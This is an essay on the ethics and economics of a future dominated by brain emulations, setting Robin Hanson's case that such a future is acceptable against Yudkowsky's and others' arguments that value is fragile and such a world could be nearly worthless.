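# Would a future of uploaded minds with little of what humans value be acceptable, and on what grounds?

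## Uploads, their economics and the question they raise

An upload is a mind produced by copying a particular human brain into software that works the same way. It is also called an "emulation" or, by the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". For more than thirty years, a small number of economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what would happen if such minds became cheap to make. Hanson thinks uploads would come to do nearly all the work and make up nearly all of civilisation, and that competition among them would erode much of what people now care about. He regards that future as acceptable, perhaps good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think it could be almost worthless. They disagree with Hanson partly about what such a world would contain and partly about what makes any world worth having.

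*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how people might make an upload. Researchers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and simulate the whole brain on a computer. If the models of the units are good enough, the upload would respond to input much as the original brain would. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if he knows the language it is written in. Some people will doubt that the upload feels anything. Hanson replies only that it must act as if it does, and that many people will therefore believe that it does.

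An uploaded mind must be an emulation of a person's brain rather than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by their internal causes. An emulation matches the brain's outputs because it runs the same processes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation need only match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

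No human has been uploaded. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the fruit fly, and no recording that captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. After popular videos showed virtual flies playing computer games, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." The wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their strength or delay.

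### Why copying drives wages down

Hanson's economic argument assumes that people will learn to copy brains before they learn to build human-level intelligence from scratch, so human labour will still be scarce and valuable when the first uploads start work. This assumption looks less safe than it did in 1994, because artificial intelligence that does not copy a brain has advanced much faster than brain emulation. If human-level artificial intelligence comes first, uploads may find little paid work, and the argument does not hold as he stated it.

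If the assumption holds, we can apply it to Hanson's own example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether more minds like hers exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with only her skills. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. Suppose instead that a lender pays for the copy's hardware and the copy repays the loan from its earnings. As long as the wage covers both the minimum and the repayments, the copy still prefers existing to not existing, and the lender makes money.

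The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each extra lawyer adds to the supply of legal work and lowers the wage a little, and uploads who accept the reasoning keep copying themselves until the wage is close to the lowest any of them will accept. Hanson thinks a few such uploads are enough to push wages this low, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman. Many of the earlier lawyers would lose their work even though the profession had grown. The process is slower in trades where no upload is trained, because the loan must also cover the cost of learning the trade.

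Suppose, for example, that 1,000 upload lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, that running each one costs $10,000 a year, including loan repayments, and that the wage halves each time the number of lawyers doubles. The first additional copy earns about $90,000 a year more than it costs. At 2,000 lawyers the wage is $50,000, and another copy earns about $40,000 more than it costs. At 5,000 the wage is $20,000 and the difference is about $10,000. At 10,000 the wage equals the running cost, so there is no reason to make more copies.

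Clients in this example spend $100 million a year on contract law both before and after the copying, and end up with ten times as much of it. The lawyers start with $90 million a year left over after paying for their hardware and end with nothing left over. Stronger demand for cheap legal work would increase the number of lawyers but leave the final wage the same. If it took four times as many lawyers to halve the wage, copying would continue until there were 100,000 of them, together earning $1 billion a year, still at $10,000 each. Total income can therefore rise steeply while every worker gets poorer, which is roughly what Hanson expects of the economy as a whole.

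The $10,000 figure is a floor only for uploads willing to work for bare running costs. If every upload held out for $30,000, copying would stop once wages fell to that level. Hanson calls this a values limit, as opposed to a subsistence limit, below which uploads could not cover their costs. He grants that few people today who would make productive uploads would accept subsistence wages, so the explosion would end early if values stayed the same. But he does not expect them to. If one capable lawyer accepts $12,000, her equally willing copies can fill the profession, and lawyers who want $30,000 will find no work. Lenders would speed this up, since the people most content with little are also the most likely to repay.

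Natural selection acts on ordinary human populations too, but children take many years to raise and train, and Hanson thinks the world has lately changed too fast for selection to keep up. An upload is ready for work as soon as its hardware is, and it passes on its values far more reliably than any parent. Selection among uploads could therefore be quick, and in Hanson's view it would favour whatever gives a line of copies the best long-run financial return. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, while those who copy for the joy of it would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Spending on "frills", his term for things that do not pay for themselves in productivity, would disappear. He thinks the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change, although a child would usually be a poor investment when an adult copy costs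 so little.

A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker running, so it leaves almost nothing to spend on things the worker does not need. Selection over many rounds of copying may also leave workers who no longer want such things.

### The society of *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016) developed the forecast into a book, *The Age of Em*, with chapters on cooling pipes, city layout, law, religion and romance. The wage argument is still central, but slightly milder. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. The lawyer above would then earn at most about $40,000 a year.

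Ems in the book are workaholics who put in perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so its day takes about a minute and a half by an ordinary clock. Most ems are what Hanson calls "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday, do one task, often an hour long, and end or retire before the day is over. Retired spurs keep running cheaply at a much slower speed. Spurs do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learns from its task is usually lost. In Hanson's telling, ems think of a spur's ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

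This population descends from very few people. All the copies of one human form a "clan", and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson put the figure at the best few hundred humans. Most ems are near their peak productive age, which is fifty or more subjective years, and children are rare.

Biological humans survive but are far outnumbered by ems. They can no longer earn a wage, so they live on what they own, much as pensioners do now, and as a group they grow rich fast because the em economy doubles every few weeks. In his 1994 essay, Hanson estimated that billions of uploads could live and work in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. The em era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though that is a very long time for minds that run a thousand times faster. Hanson does not claim to know what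 would follow it.

The ems of the book are poor in that they have little to spare, but they need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, and they spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson says that ems reject many values his readers hold dear, and also that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." Both claims are forecasts, and the second depends heavily on the selection described above, since people who hated such a life would seldom be the ones with millions of copies.

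### The exchange of December 2008

Late in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of black boxes that he assumed to be much like people, only cheaper and more numerous. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson (2008) partly conceded the point, saying that, to a first approximation, economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in their models are human. He thought this a reasonable simplification, as when a physicist treats a surface as frictionless. It works well enough for predicting wages, because the copied lawyers lower the wage whatever they value. For the same reason, the prediction doesn't help us judge whether their world is worth having.

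That question came up the same day, 9 December, under another post, *Two Visions Of Heritage*. In the post, Hanson described what the past passes on to the future as a growing stock of innovations in cells, minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industry. The stock included beliefs and values, and competition had built most of it. He expected people who became ems to rely far less on the innovations from biology, hunting and farming, but still heavily on those from human minds and industry. Their values would keep changing as the stock grew. He contrasted this with the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small team of geniuses builds a machine that takes over the world and remakes it according to whatever the team told it to value.

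Yudkowsky answered that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and then turned to Hanson's. He wrote that Hanson did not seem very upset that values would change, and asked him for an example of such a change and whether he would call any change a disaster. Naively, Yudkowsky wrote, one would expect a future in which very few agents share your utility function (your ranking of outcomes by how much you want them) to contain very little that you consider good. If Hanson did not expect this, he must value some things that more or less arbitrary future agents would bring about. Yudkowsky asked what good thing Hanson expected to be realised even if almost no one valued it for itself. If the answer was "nothing", Yudkowsky argued, the universe Hanson had sketched was empty of value, and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

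The word "naively" matters because getting from "few agents share your values" to "little of what you value exists" takes two assumptions. The first is that good things do not come about unless somebody aims at them. The second is that an outcome that nearly matches your values is worth little. For the second, Yudkowsky relies on the fragility of value, the claim that losing even one component of human values can remove most of an outcome's worth.

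Hanson replied that his vision was of the universe as it is, not as he wants it to be. He gave the example of ems whose values have changed so that they are only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies of them are still alive. He could see why they would have such values, and this did not seem terrible to him.

In the first part of this, Hanson claims to be forecasting, as he did again in the 2016 interview, where he told MIT IDE that he was not advocating the em world. That is a fair thing for a forecaster to say, but it does not answer Yudkowsky, because someone who predicts an outcome correctly can still be asked whether it is worth a great effort to avoid. In the second part, he judges only that a single change would be tolerable, and he names no good that the future would contain. He has given fuller reasons for approval elsewhere, including the number of creatures who would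 find their lives worth living, but he left the main question open in the 2008 thread.

### Values held and values realised

The phrase "a future with little of what humans value" can mean two things, and the exchange uses it in both senses without distinguishing them. It can mean that the inhabitants do not want what we want, or that their world does not contain the things that are good by our standard.

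In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks that ems might come to have a weaker inclination for art than humans have, but he also expects them to spend their leisure in virtual realities of spectacular beauty and artistry. Ems who care little about art could therefore live surrounded by it, perhaps because attractive surroundings keep a team in good spirits and cost almost nothing to copy. Someone who values beautiful things for their own sake would find plenty to admire there. But ems could also love painting as much as any human ever has and never paint, because they work every waking hour for a wage that covers only their hardware, most of them as spurs that end the same evening.

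So a critic who establishes that uploads would not share our values has not yet shown that their world would be worthless. A defender can point out that uploads begin as copies of people and may want recognisably human things for a long time, but must also show that they would get some of those things.

This separation isn't possible for some goods. A painting can hang in a room where nobody cares for it, but friendship consists partly in two people caring about each other. If ems lost all such concern, there would be no friendship for an outside judge to count, however smoothly their teams worked together. Yudkowsky's naive expectation is therefore correct for goods like friendship. How much of a future's worth is at stake then depends on how many of the things a person values are like friendship rather than the painting.

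Hanson's own example, death, is harder to classify. The ems' attitude changes, so that they no longer mind death very much, but whether their world is also worse depends on why death is bad. One view is that death is bad because it cuts off someone who wants to go on living. On that view, a spur that ends calmly at the close of its day, with a thousand near-identical copies still at work, loses little. A second view is that death is bad because somebody's life is over, whatever that person felt about it. A society run on spurs would then contain more death than any human society has known, and the calm of the dying would not reduce the total. Hanson's remark that it does not seem terrible fits the first view, but he did not argue for that view in the thread, so a reader who holds the second has no reason to be reassured.

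## The case that an upload future would be acceptable

In 2008 Hanson did not tell Yudkowsky what good he expected in a world where few agents were trying to bring it about. He has since given several reasons for accepting such a world, in online discussions, in *The Age of Em*, and in debates about artificial intelligence. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Trillions of additional lives

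In 2012 Hanson discussed his scenario online with the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and several others. One participant thought Hanson had been evasive about whether people should work for or against the upload future, and asked him how it compared with life now. Hanson objected that nobody faces that choice, but he agreed to compare a history in which humanity carries on without ems with one in which ems arrive as he expects. In the second history, which sounded good to him, trillions of ems lead lives worth living, in addition to the billions of humans who would have existed anyway and whose quality of life would be much the same.

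Hanson's comparison is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the forecast, because no human loses anything and a great many others gain a life. It does assume that extra lives count as a gain, which is disputed in population ethics. It also covers only two histories, one with ems and one without. Suppose the available hardware could run either ten trillion ems at bare subsistence or one trillion with ten times as much each to spend. By Hanson's reasoning, both are better than no ems, but his comparison doesn't help us choose between them.

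Hanson put numbers on a similar comparison four years later, when the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asked him about the value of different futures. On a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best, Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without any artificial intelligence until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, he would still give it 4.9. He said he gave the 5 because a civilisation with ems would have a decent chance of continuing further, so by then much of the value he saw lay in what ems might lead to, and less in the ems' own lives.

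On these figures, losing every biological human subtracts 0.1 points, a thirtieth of the 3 points that the arrival of ems adds. If the scale can also be used to weigh gambles, a 40 percent chance of reaching the em stage and a 60 percent chance of the worst case would be as good as a safe future without artificial intelligence, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. Hanson did not draw this conclusion, and his quick answers to a blogger's questions may not support it, but they do show how heavily he weighs the long run against the people now alive.

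Caplan was appalled, because he thought the extinction of humanity would be the worst thing that had ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the scale covers the value of the whole future. He also said that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think a creature must be built from particular atoms to be conscious or to matter. That is a good answer to someone who thinks ems would feel nothing, but it does not answer a critic who counts ems fully and still believes that people already alive have a claim not to be replaced.

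### If ems are too poor, so were most people

Hanson also argued from consistency in a 2012 exchange with Armstrong. Ems would earn little more than subsistence, but so did most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals have lived the same way. Someone who thinks em lives are not worth living therefore seems bound to think the same of those lives. He must then regard his own life as a rare exception, and may wonder whether it justifies all that his ancestors went through to produce it. Hanson suggested that such a person would want above all to stop change, so that people very much like him stayed in charge.

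Armstrong replied that he would have preferred those past lives to be better, not more numerous. He also did not want to keep people like himself in charge. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of himself, if that was necessary to avoid a Malthusian future, in which the population grows until nobody has anything to spare. He wanted many kinds of change, towards more freedom and more fun, and objected specifically to change towards a world with little individual choice and a great deal of death.

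It seems right that a life can be worth living and still be a poor thing to aim for. Parents in a village that often went hungry may have been glad to be alive but still hoped their children would live somewhere else. Hanson's argument therefore defeats the objection that em lives would be worse than no life, but not the objection that we should try for something better.

Another participant suggested instead that a moral theory need only be consistent about the future, because nobody can choose whether the past happened. That concedes more than Armstrong needs to. If poverty and hard work would make an em's life not worth living, it is hard to see why they did not do the same to a peasant's.

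### Disowning our descendants

In the blog post *On Disowning Descendants*, Hanson compares people who reject the em era to parents who disown a child. He accepts that disowning can make sense when a child deeply betrays the parents' values, but he thinks the parents should first study the child carefully. If their son refuses to fight for his country or takes a job with a cigarette maker, they should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper.

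Hanson asks for the same care with distant descendants. Foragers who lived beside farmers often despised the farmers' way of life, and farmers have often said harsh things about industrial life. The next era may differ from ours by as much. Some readers will want to fight it even if it would contain far more creatures who consider their lives worth living and would be much better at preventing the extinction of civilisation. Hanson advises these readers to look first at what its typical residents enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to the criticisms those residents would make of us. He tells those who still feel compelled to reject it, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

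So the post argues for looking at the em era before judging it, but doesn't defend the era itself. Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants because they are strange. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks culture has carried most of these for at least ten thousand years. Artificial minds that people train to express love, laughter, art and law would inherit such genes. The essay is about artificial intelligence in general, but its point about descent is stronger for uploads, because they start as copies of particular people.

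Hanson compares the space of possible minds to outer space, as somewhere our descendants might spread. Someone might want to keep everybody on Earth because space is so much larger that its settlers would one day outnumber and perhaps kill those who stayed behind. Hanson says that as long as everyone still lives on Earth, there is no rival population to favour Earth against, and that the settlers would be our own descendants.

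One reply is that people need not want what natural selection favours. A couple who use contraception to spend their lives painting are not reasoning badly, even if they pass on no genes. The comparison with space also assumes that the settlers keep something we care about. Katja Grace, an artificial intelligence researcher, pressed this point in a debate with Hanson. According to the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, she objected that settlers might gain vast resources but change so much that we would see nothing of value in them.

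Hanson doubted that these minds would become so unrecognisable, since people are making them in their own image. He also said that having any descendants carries the risk that they will forget what matters to us, and that our ancestors took the same risk when they had us. He thought trying to reduce this risk was neither feasible nor fair. Engineers in 1960 built the computers they wanted without trying to decide what all later computers could be like, and he thought it would have gone badly if they had.

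Hanson also asked Grace how general the values were that she wanted to keep. Someone might not mind losing a song as long as people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they liked music, or even losing music as long as they enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He could find no principle for stopping at one level rather than another. Grace said that you have reason to preserve whatever you actually value. I think that answers him only if people know roughly where they would stop, and Hanson doubts that they do.

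Some of the wish to control descendants may come from what Hanson has called "moral arrogance", or overestimating one's ability to know what is best. The blogger Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, agreed that this explains part of the disagreement between generations. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because two generations could each be modest about what they know and still want different things.

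### Whether past change is a good precedent

Much of the appeal of Hanson's argument comes from history. Values have changed enormously and most of us don't regret it, so we might expect not to regret later changes either if we could see them properly. But we may just have been lucky in how values have changed so far.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this line in another debate that Lantz paraphrased. He thought an ancient Greek brought into the present would see a lot of good in it once the shock wore off, and Mowshowitz himself would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replied with a list of things the ancients would have hated, including our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for elders and our habit of putting romance before duty to family. He then asked whether we should expect most future societies to have positive value if most past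 ones did. Mowshowitz thought not. He attributed the good record to specific features of biological humans, and he thought most possible changes would be bad.

Uploads would begin with many of those features, so the reply is weaker against them than against minds designed from scratch. But competition among uploads would affect those features, and so would the changes Hanson expects engineers to make to uploaded minds.

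The record is also suspect because we judge it with values that the process gave us. Whatever the past had produced, the people alive now would probably have approved of it. Foragers had less reason to approve of farming, which could spread because farmers raised bigger armies, even where they ate worse and worked harder than the foragers they displaced. Hanson's advice to see the em era as its residents see it has the same defect, because selection would have shaped their approval too. Their approval is some evidence that they are not miserable, but weak evidence that we should want their world.

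Some past changes in values may also have come from people thinking about what they wanted. A comment in the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* suggests that our evolved values conflict with one another, and that we notice the conflicts as we reflect and as new situations bring them out. Many people, for example, would like to be rid of their inherited hostility to outsiders. Changes that came from reflection give us little reason to trust changes that happen because some ems earn more than others. Hanson told Mowshowitz that argument has seldom changed people's values, and that attitudes mostly follow circumstances. If he is right, the past is more like the em future, but we also have less reason to think that the past went well for any reason but luck.

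### How *The Age of Em* judges its own world

Hanson asks whether the world he describes is good or bad only in the second-to-last chapter of *The Age of Em*. In *Choices*, he says the answer depends on the criteria. Many people care little about anything beyond the near future, so the em era doesn't matter to them however it turns out. Others care mainly about the very distant future, so the em era matters to them only through its effects on later ages, which the book does not cover.

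For everyone else, he begins with the standard people seem to apply when asked about a distant future. He cites a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to evaluate different versions of the year 2050. Participants cared most about how honest, sincere, warm, caring and friendly people would be. They cared a bit about self-discipline, humility, tradition, equality, meaning in life and the environment, and hardly at all about wealth, pleasure, freedom, crime, disease or scientific progress.

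Hanson concludes that the em world does well by this standard. Elsewhere in the book, he expects competition for work to favour people who are agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. Most ems would also be subjectively old, and he expects older minds to lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust one another more. He argues that the em world also does well on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, noting that productive people are happier. Humans would no longer be the centre of attention, and ems would feel gratitude towards them but not respect.

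Hanson's own explanation of the survey weakens the first of these results. He suggests that people think about the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking partly serves to make a good impression, so they stress kindness to show respect for shared norms. In that case their answers reflect how they want to appear, and a future that matches those answers may be good or bad. The people surveyed also cared somewhat about equality, and Hanson expects em cities, families and firms to be more unequal than ours.

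The utilitarian result depends on why productive people are happier. Today they usually get more money, status and security than others do. In an em economy, nearly every worker would be extremely productive but would earn only about what the hardware costs, so if those rewards explain the happiness, most of that happiness would disappear. If cheerful people simply work better, employers would choose them to copy, and ems might be happy on very little. Hanson's argument requires this second explanation to be largely true.

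### How much anyone can change

In the 2012 discussion, Hanson added that people overestimate their personal influence on such large and remote matters. He argued that we cannot choose between uploads, other artificial intelligence and neither, but we might make an upload world arrive a little sooner or make the transition to it a little more stable.

*The Age of Em* makes recommendations on this scale. Hanson suggests speeding up research on models of brain cells, encouraging people to diversify what they own, and mixing em and human institutions. He recommends diversifying because he forecasts that humans will no longer be able to earn wages. The advice about cell models concerns which of the technologies needed for ems arrives last: cheap computers, detailed brain scans or good cell models. If computers are ready last, people can see ems coming, and Hanson expects a broad transition. He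 expects a narrow, unanticipated one if cell models are last, so developing them early makes that outcome less likely.

But even bringing the transition forward by a year requires somebody to decide that earlier is better. Hanson accepted this in 2012, when a participant asked why he offered his analysis as a guide to policy if nobody could do much. He answered that people with only a small influence still want to think about how to use it. Limited influence may therefore be a reason to spend less effort opposing the em future, but it is not a reason to approve of it. One participant suspected "sour grapes", meaning that Hanson had decided the future was inevitable and then persuaded himself that he had wanted it all along.

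The Future of Life Institute's *Age of Em Review* describes interviews with many people who worry about the future, who repeatedly said that we can influence it. Hanson sometimes reasons as though humanity can, even if individuals cannot. As Lantz paraphrases him, he told Grace he feared that people would coordinate worldwide to prevent strange changes, much as they held back nuclear energy, and that civilisation would then stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread across the nearest million galaxies with values very different from ours.

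This is a better argument than the one from limited influence because it includes an alternative and an objection to that alternative. It also depends on humanity as a whole being able to choose between very different futures. If it can, people need to know whether expansion by descendants with other values is better than staying small, and a critic who thinks those descendants would have nothing of value will see little reason to prefer expansion.

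### Value change since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns against building superhuman artificial intelligence. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviews the book. By his account, they argue that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Nobody could easily have predicted from our evolution, for example, that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Likewise, they say, we can't predict what today's artificial minds will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. They add that joyful minds are rare among possible minds, so the AIs that outlived us would probably contain little of value.

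Hanson objects that this argument would prove far too much, because it would also apply to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a large, changed "them", we can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. He does not think the faster pace of change in machines answers this objection, because culture changes people quickly too, and he cares about how much the creatures experience in the meantime rather than how much clock time passes. He also doubts that happiness is rare, that we can learn nothing about later wants from training and selection, and that all our influence must come at the start.

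This argument works against someone who fears machines but doesn't worry about what humans might become. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky, who complained in 2008 that Hanson's ems might end up with nothing of value. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares see changes among human descendants as minor because they consider culture less important than DNA. Competition among ems would test that view, since it could change both what ems learn and, within limits, the inherited design of their minds.

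A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* compares value to an engine. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a good engine, yet competent engineers can improve one, while random changes to the blueprint will break it. The analogy answers the charge of proving too much by separating change that people guide from change that merely happens. But selection among ems would not be random either, because it would preserve whatever is profitable. A defender of the em future therefore has to show that what is profitable includes enough of what we value.

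People disagree about how well we can predict what selection will produce. When another writer reposted Hanson's review in January 2026, Falk Lieder commented that a taste for ice cream was predictable after all, because evolution gives animals simple detectors for things that helped them survive, and a new food can set off the same detectors. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess, comedy or monasteries, which nobody could have foreseen from first principles. If the effects of selection are so hard to foresee, Yudkowsky cannot be sure that ems would lose such things, and Hanson cannot be sure that they would keep them or find anything as good.

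Hanson also worries about cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's values that selection no longer keeps in check. In his post *Directed Culture Trials*, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. It seems odd that he is so worried about our values when he is so relaxed about those of ems.

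Hanson's two attitudes are consistent if he objects to maladaptive change rather than to all change. The idea is already in *The Age of Em*, where he says that rich societies face less of the pressure that once turned foragers into farmers, so they can keep up behaviour that does not help them last. He expects later generations to become poor and adaptive again, and the em era to move in that direction. On this reading, he would worry about a culture whose members stopped wanting children, however much they enjoyed their lives, but not about ems who cared less about art, provided they could sustain themselves.

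That makes his position consistent, but it also weakens his case. He asks readers to treat their attachment to their own values as a partiality they should examine, then judges present values by a standard of his own, whether they help a culture survive. If he may tell his own generation that its values are drifting in the wrong direction, it is hard to see why that generation may not say the same about its descendants. This also weakens his argument from fairness, because when our ancestors took the risk that we would stop wanting what they wanted, they also took the risk that we would become badly adapted.

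Adaptation matters to anyone who wants there to be descendants, because nobody will survive if their values lead to collapse. It guarantees very little beyond survival. The spurs in Hanson's book would be well adapted to working for an hour and then ending, but whether their world is worth having would still depend on what else was in it.

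## The case that it would be almost worthless

Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals in detail. It must also have inherited what he calls metamorals, the standards people use to revise their morals. For example, someone who gives up a prejudice because it strikes her as unfair is using a metamoral.

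Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who enjoy things he can't imagine and whose life stories he could never understand, and he says a good future would look like this. But he thinks people who would let the future go its own way imagine only attractive strangeness. His usual example of the alternative is a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips by turning everything within its reach into them. He and Hanson agree that strangeness alone is no objection to a future, but they disagree about whether it would contain anything to admire if nobody made sure that it did.

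The argument has three premises. First, people value many things, and these values come from the history of human evolution, so another intelligent mind need not share them. Second, losing just one of these values can sometimes make the whole future worthless. Third, valuable things come about because someone who values them works to create them, so if no such mind is left, nothing will restore what has been lost.

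Evolution is an exception to the last premise, because it produced creatures who sing and fall in love without aiming to. Yudkowsky accepts this and calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". A defender of uploads could argue that the same might happen again unplanned, but one success is weak evidence, and we judge it a success by tastes that evolution gave us.

### A mind that never gets bored

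Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach.

Suppose there is room for a million experiences. The best possible one rates 10, and a million different good ones would average 7. A mind without boredom adds up the ratings, gets 10 million for repeating the best experience and 7 million for variety, and chooses repetition. A person who counts each experience only the first time it happens gets 7 million for the varied future and 10 for the repeated one. She agrees with the mind about how good each experience is, but the future it prefers is worth almost nothing to her.

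The size of the loss depends on how quickly repetition reduces value. If each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, the repeated future rates 20 instead of 10, which makes no practical difference. If every repeat keeps a tenth of the original value, the repeated future rates about 1 million, or a seventh of the varied future's rating. That would be a terrible loss, but the future would not be worthless.

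In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a decent number of humans, including various friends of his, are content with the best things happening again and again. By their standards, the mind in the example has made no mistake.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored the way humans do. Trying new things is useful, but that explains only a limited amount of exploring. Someone who has 1,000 dinners ahead of her in a new city, and cares only about good food, might try 30 restaurants and then eat at the best one 970 times. Humans want something new even after they have found the best, and he thinks this is a peculiarity of how we evolved. If the restaurants kept changing, an efficient diner would have to keep exploring, so a competitive world may preserve a good deal of curiosity, though mostly about things that help in the competition.

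*Value is Fragile* gives two other examples. In one, a mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether an unconscious mind could make such discoveries.

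### Whether worth adds or multiplies

Two simple formulas make it easier to see what the argument assumes. Suppose a future has ten valuable components, such as friendship, humour and variety, and give each a score x between 0 (absent) and 1 (as good as it could be). The worth W of the future might be the average of the ten scores:

W = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

Or it might be their product:

W = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

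Both formulas give 1 to a perfect future, but they respond very differently to losses.

| Change from a perfect future | Worth if components add | Worth if components multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One component disappears | 0.90 | 0 |
| One component falls to 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All ten fall to 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All ten fall to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

If the components of value add, a future without boredom or humour would be only a tenth worse, which is far from worthless. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires some components to multiply, but not all, because he writes that certain single losses would destroy all value and that others would not. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thinks that the loss of any one would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might even want to be friends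 with an alien species that had independently evolved just these three.

A formula closer to his view would multiply sympathy, boredom and consciousness (s, b and c) and add up the other seven:

W = s × b × c × (0.3 + 0.1 × the sum of the other seven)

With these invented weights, a future without humour keeps 0.9 of its worth, and a future with only the three essential qualities keeps 0.3. A future without consciousness has no worth.

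One reason to multiply the values of the goods on the list, rather than add them, is that some goods are necessary for others. If nobody is conscious, nobody enjoys music or friendship, so losing consciousness eliminates all the value that lies in someone's experience. Variety works similarly for people who care about it, because repetition reduces the value they give to every other good. Sympathy is necessary for love and friendship, though not for mathematics. Humour seems different, since people in a world without jokes could still love one another and prove theorems. The length of the list gives us no reason to multiply, because we can add up a long list as easily as a short one.

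So the second premise is convincing for consciousness, plausible for variety and doubtful for most other things people value. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on *Overcoming Bias*, and he does not attempt one in the essay. The result also depends on the judge's values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have no reason to regret a galaxy of paperclips, because it would contain no suffering.

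### Missing parts and small errors

In each of Yudkowsky's examples, a component disappears completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that we can learn little from them about smaller changes. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and the result wouldn't look human, but a program that has learned from many photographs hardly ever makes that mistake. Similarly, a person who tried to write down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a machine that learned them from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes. Grace finds it hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster if a powerful machine had a slightly different concept of justice, or gave slightly too much weight to satisfaction relative to joy.

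Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate every possible future from 0 to 100, and their ratings of the same future never differ by more than 3 points. If Ann chooses her favourite, Ben gets a future at most 6 points below his own favourite. Ann rates Ben's favourite at most 3 points lower than he does, and her own at most 3 points higher than he does. If Ben rated his favourite more than 6 points above hers, Ann would have preferred his favourite too.

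A disaster therefore requires two people to disagree widely about at least some futures. In the boredom example they do, although they might not find out for a long time. Nobody has lived the same hour a million times, so they could agree about every life they had ever heard of. They would still disagree about a future filled with such repetition, and one of them would choose it if she had the power.

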